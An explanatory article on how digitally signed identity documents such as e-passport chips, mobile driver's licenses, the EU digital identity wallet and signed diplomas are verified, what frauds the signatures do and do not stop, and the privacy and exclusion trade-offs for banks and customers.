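Suppose Dana opens her account with a passport instead of her driver's license. The bank's app first photographs the machine-readable zone, because reading the chip typically requires details printed there. This requirement stops a stranger from reading the chip through her bag. Dana then holds her phone against the passport.

The chip sends its data in numbered groups, with the MRZ in the first and the portrait in the second. It also sends a list of the groups' hashes, which the issuing country has signed. The software calculates the hash of each group it has read and compares it with the matching hash on the list. It then checks the signature on the list, using a public key from a file called a document signer certificate.

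A forger could supply his own certificate, so the software must also check where the certificate came from. The country signs each document signer certificate with a higher-level key. The software checks that signature against the country's main certificate, which the bank must already have from a source it trusts. It also checks whether the country has revoked the document signer certificate. ICAO requires countries to publish a new revocation list every 90 days, even if they have revoked nothing.

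Suppose a forger changes the birth year in the chip of Utopia's specimen passport from 1974 to 1984. The hash of the first data group then no longer matches the one in the signed list of hashes. If he changes the list too, Utopia's signature no longer matches the list. If he signs the new list with his own key, his certificate doesn't trace back to Utopia. Anyone can recalculate the passport's check digits with a public formula, but creating a new valid signature requires Utopia's private key.

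A perfect picture of the passport fails even sooner, because the signature is in the chip and not on the page. (Some documents do have a signed barcode, which ICAO calls a visible digital seal. A photograph preserves that signature, but so does a photocopy.)

The signature check has no threshold to adjust, because a signature is either valid or invalid. Genuine passports can still fail the check for reasons such as a broken chip or a missing certificate.

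Anyone who stole a country's signing key could make false passports that pass the check. To limit the damage, countries commonly use a document signer key for no more than three months or 100,000 passports, whichever comes first. If a key leaked, the country could revoke its certificate, but up to 100,000 genuine passports would also fail the check. Remote checks are also vulnerable at the customer's phone, where a tampered app could report that the passport had passed, so the bank's server should do the calculations.

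### Copied chips

If someone copies all of a chip's data to another chip, the copy has the same hashes and signature, so it passes. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) states this limit. Inverid, a company that sells chip-reading software, considers detecting such copies as important as telling an original passport from a photocopy.

A copied chip is of limited use because it still contains the original holder's name and portrait, so the fraudster has to look like that person or defeat the face check. Its advantage over a stolen passport is that the owner still has the original and won't report it missing.

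Active Authentication is one of two optional tests that can expose a copied chip. The original chip holds a secret key that it never sends out. The passport reader sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the reader checks the signature with the matching public key, which is part of the data the country signed. A copy has the public key but not the secret key, so it can't sign the new number, and a signature recorded from an earlier check won't match it.

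Chip Authentication uses a shared secret instead. In another toy example, the chip's secret key is 6, and its public key is 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. The reader picks a temporary secret, 15, and sends the chip 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. Each side can now combine its own secret with the number it received from the other:

19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

They use the result to encrypt the rest of their exchange. A copied chip has the 8 and receives the 19, but with numbers of realistic size it can't compute the shared result without one of the secrets, so it can't continue the exchange.

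Chip Authentication also protects privacy better than Active Authentication. In Active Authentication, a government could send the chip a coded time and place instead of a random number, and the chip's signature would be lasting evidence that the passport was there at that time. Chip Authentication leaves no such evidence, because the passport reader also has the shared secret and could have been used to fabricate the whole exchange.

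ICAO requires the issuer to sign the data on a passport chip, but each country decides whether its chips support a test for detecting copies. Whoever reads a chip doesn't have to run that test, even if the chip supports it.

### Who can check a chip

ICAO warns that a passport with a chip has little advantage over an older one if border control doesn't authenticate the chip. To authenticate chips, an inspector needs certificates from many countries. ICAO runs a directory for exchanging these certificates, but its list of participants has 107 entries, so at least 33 of the more than 140 issuers don't participate. Poland, Portugal and Greece, for example, issue passports with chips but aren't on the list.

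If a country is missing from the directory, its certificates may still be available elsewhere. Countries can exchange certificates directly, and some publish signed "master lists" of the certificates they have collected, including those of countries outside the directory. Someone who finds the same certificate in several lists has more reason to trust it.

ICAO launched a new version of the directory in March 2026. Security Today's *ICAO updates e-passport verification platform with advance biometrics sharing options* reports that the new version will help airlines and airports authenticate documents remotely through smartphones. The aviation magazine Airways reports that the directory distributes certificates and doesn't store travelers' personal information.

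A bank can get certificates too, but its customers also need a document with a chip and a phone that can read it. An ordinary upload page can't read a chip. In the United States, the most common identity document is the driver's license, which generally has no such chip.

### Mobile driver's licenses

A mobile driver's license (mDL) is a signed digital license on the holder's phone. The international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 describes how to present one in person, and a companion specification covers online use. As with a passport, the issuer signs a list of hashes, but in an mDL each item, such as the name, the birth date, the portrait or a statement like "over 21", has its own hash. The phone sends only the items the holder agrees to share, and the recipient's software checks them against the signed list.

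A short item would be easy to guess from its hash. There are only about 36,500 dates in a century, so a shop could hash every one and find the customer's date of birth. The issuer therefore adds a random number to each item before hashing it, and the phone shares that number only when it shares the item.

The signed data also include a public key for the phone, which holds the matching secret key. The phone uses the secret key during each presentation to show that it isn't a copy. This test is optional for passports but a normal part of using an mDL. A screenshot can't pass it because it doesn't contain the secret key. An app that imitates a digital ID, like the one Polish police investigated in October 2026, might fool a shop assistant who just looks at the screen, but it can't pass a signature check.

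California and Colorado are among the states that issue mobile driver's licenses (mDLs). NIST (2026) wrote in November that mDLs could help people do business more securely but that there were still few ways to use them.

Several parts of the US government tried to change this during 2026. In March, NIST published a first draft of *Digital Identities* (Choong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which explains how banks can use mobile driver's licenses (mDLs) to identify customers. Biometric Update's *NIST publishes draft guidelines for financial firms implementing mDLs* reported that the trust system still needed work. A bank has to obtain and trust the certificates of each state's motor vehicle department, much as a border officer needs each country's certificates to check passports.

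NIST's *Updated Draft Guidelines* (2026), announced on November 19, split the guide into a general volume and one for banks. Five of the ten largest banks took part in the project. The drafts cover revoked licenses, the risk from quantum computers, and applications made on the same phone that holds the license. They are open for comment until December 20.

In September, federal regulators said that banks and credit unions could use mDLs and other government-issued digital credentials to verify customers (Kimery, 2026, *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*). The Treasury's FinCEN also permits this, but banks remain responsible for complying with the identification rules (McConvey, 2026, *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance*). Banks therefore have one less reason to hesitate over accepting mDLs, though they are not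 required to accept them.

Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service, added mDLs the same month (Kimery, 2026, *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*). Kimery (2026) also reports in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* that Congress is advancing digital identity based on cryptography in response to AI fraud and mass breaches of identity data.

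### The European wallet and signed diplomas

The European digital identity wallet is a phone app for storing many kinds of signed documents. EU countries have until December 24, 2026 to offer one. By mid-September, only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The two accounts may differ over what counts as a finished wallet, since the European Commission is still developing the certification requirements.

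The wallet will hold an identity card, driving license, disability certificate and education records. It uses the mDL format and another that also lets holders share single items of data. Its security depends partly on how a country checks someone's identity before loading it onto a phone. If the country accepts a photographed card and a selfie, a forger who fools that check once can receive a genuine signed credential. This is why ANSSI and BSI's 2025 paper on remote identity checks dealt specifically with people setting up the wallet. The government has an advantage over a bank here because it can compare the selfie with the portrait in its own files.

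A university can digitally sign a diploma the way a country signs a passport. An employer's software checks the signature, and the check fails if a graduate has changed the grade or the date. MIT offered digital diplomas to 111 graduates in a 2017 pilot. Universities have adopted them one by one, and there is no worldwide directory of university keys comparable to ICAO's.

The lack of a directory matters because anyone can create a key. Axact's fictitious colleges could have signed every diploma they sold, and the signatures would have been mathematically valid. Employers also need a reliable list of which keys belong to accredited institutions. Such a list wouldn't have exposed the diplomas from the Florida nursing schools, which were real institutions. A signed diploma may not include a portrait or a key for the holder's phone, so the employer must still check that the applicant is the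 graduate named on it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the issuer approved the data, but the issuer may have been wrong, and the person presenting the document may not be the person it was issued to. The table covers the case where the passport supports a test for copied chips and the bank compares a selfie with the signed portrait.

| Fraud | Signature check | Test for copies | Selfie against signed portrait |
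| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture or reprint of a passport | Fails | Fails | No signed portrait |
| Copied chip | Passes | Fails | Passes only for a lookalike |
| Stolen passport | Passes | Passes | Passes only for a lookalike |
| Passport issued on a forged birth certificate | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Passport with a morphed portrait | Passes | Passes | Should pass for both people |

The selfie column assumes a perfect face check. A fraudster with a stolen passport could also try to get past the check with a mask or a deepfake.

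Reporting a passport stolen doesn't invalidate the digital signature on its chip. ICAO's revocation lists cover certificates, not individual passports, so the bank or border officer has to check separately whether the passport number has been reported stolen.

Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* calls a passport obtained by a false application a "falsely obtained genuine". As signed credentials spread, fraudsters will probably put more effort into deceiving issuers, because deceiving an issuer once produces a document that passes everywhere. Signatures are more useful against stolen blanks, because a thief can print a name and portrait on a blank passport but can't sign the data for its chip.

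In a relay, a fraudster passes messages between a bank and somebody else's genuine credential. For instance, he could run a website that asks visitors to prove their age, then forward a bank's request to a visitor's phone. The phone has the right key, so it answers correctly. One defense is to show the holder who is asking and include the address of the website the holder is visiting in what the phone signs, so the bank can check that the address is its own. This is easier when the customer applies on the phone that holds the license, because the browser can pass the address to the wallet. If the customer scans a code from a computer screen instead, the wallet may not receive the address of the website that displayed it.

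Someone can also lend a friend their phone and its unlock code. The phone's own fingerprint or face check shows only that the user is someone the phone has been set up to recognize. To find out whether that person is the license holder, the bank has to request the signed portrait and compare it with a new selfie.

### Privacy

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) examines whether the EU can make its wallet untraceable. The government need not learn where people use their documents, as some fear, because anyone with the public key can check a signature without contacting the issuer. Checking whether a license has been revoked makes this privacy harder to preserve. If a shop asked the issuer about each license as a customer presented it, the issuer could build a record of the holder's movements. The shop can avoid this by downloading a list that covers many licenses at once, but the list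 may be a few hours out of date.

Companies could also track people by comparing the credential data they receive. If a phone presents the same signature and public key to a bank and a pharmacy, the two can tell that they have the same customer, even if neither asked for a name. The issuer can prevent this by issuing many copies of the credential, each with a different key and signature, as long as the phone uses each copy only once. The issuer could still link the copies if the companies shared their records with it. A zero-knowledge proof protects against this too, because it lets the phone show that it holds a validly signed credential without revealing the signature.

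The Portugal News' *European Digital Identity Wallet set to launch in 2027* (2026) reports that supporters stress users will have more control over what they share. For example, a bar can learn that a customer is over 21 without seeing her address. But websites that never asked for a passport scan may start requesting signed data once sharing it takes only a tap. To limit this, EU law requires businesses to register and state in advance what they intend to request. Leaked signed data can also do more harm than a leaked scan, because a buyer can verify that it is authentic.

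These protections do not cover what a website records about its visitors in other ways. In October, *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* (Kimery, 2026) described concerns about a persistent browser identifier and analytics on Login.gov. Even if a phone shares only the holder's age, the website could still recognize the browser on the next visit.

### Customers without a chip or a suitable phone

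Some people have no passport, and some have an old phone or none at all. Chips also break. Under ICAO's standard, a passport with an unusable chip isn't necessarily invalid, and officials can rely on its other security features. This is fair to honest travelers, but a counterfeit without a working chip may then face only the older checks.

A bank has the same problem if it accepts a photographed card as an alternative. Suppose 100,000 people apply, including 1,000 forgers, and 80% of the honest applicants use a signed credential. The forgers will all send pictures, so the signed credentials by themselves don't stop any of them, but they do raise the share of forgeries among the pictures the bank receives. The figures below use the error rates of Incode's detector from the 2025 competition, at the threshold where it accepts 1% of forgeries.

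| | Everyone sends a picture | 80% of honest applicants use a signed credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest applicants who send a picture | 99,000 | 19,800 |
| Share of pictures that are forged | 1% | 4.8% |
| Genuine applicants flagged | 22,810 | 4,562 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4% | 18% |

The bank flags far fewer people, so it can afford to be stricter with the rest. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest now costs about $225 in reviews for each extra forgery stopped, down from about $1,130.

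That is good for the bank but bad for honest applicants who have only a card to photograph, because they are about nine times as likely to be flagged at the strictest threshold as at the loosest. If most people adopt digital credentials, banks will have a reason to make applying with a photographed card harder, even if nobody intends to exclude anyone. The usual reply to concerns about exclusion is that the credentials are optional, as officials say of the European wallet, but that would not remove the banks' incentive.

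Signed credentials could help some people who struggle with current checks. A blind customer may find it easier to approve a request on her phone than to line up a card in a camera frame, if the app works with her screen reader and she can set it up without a selfie.
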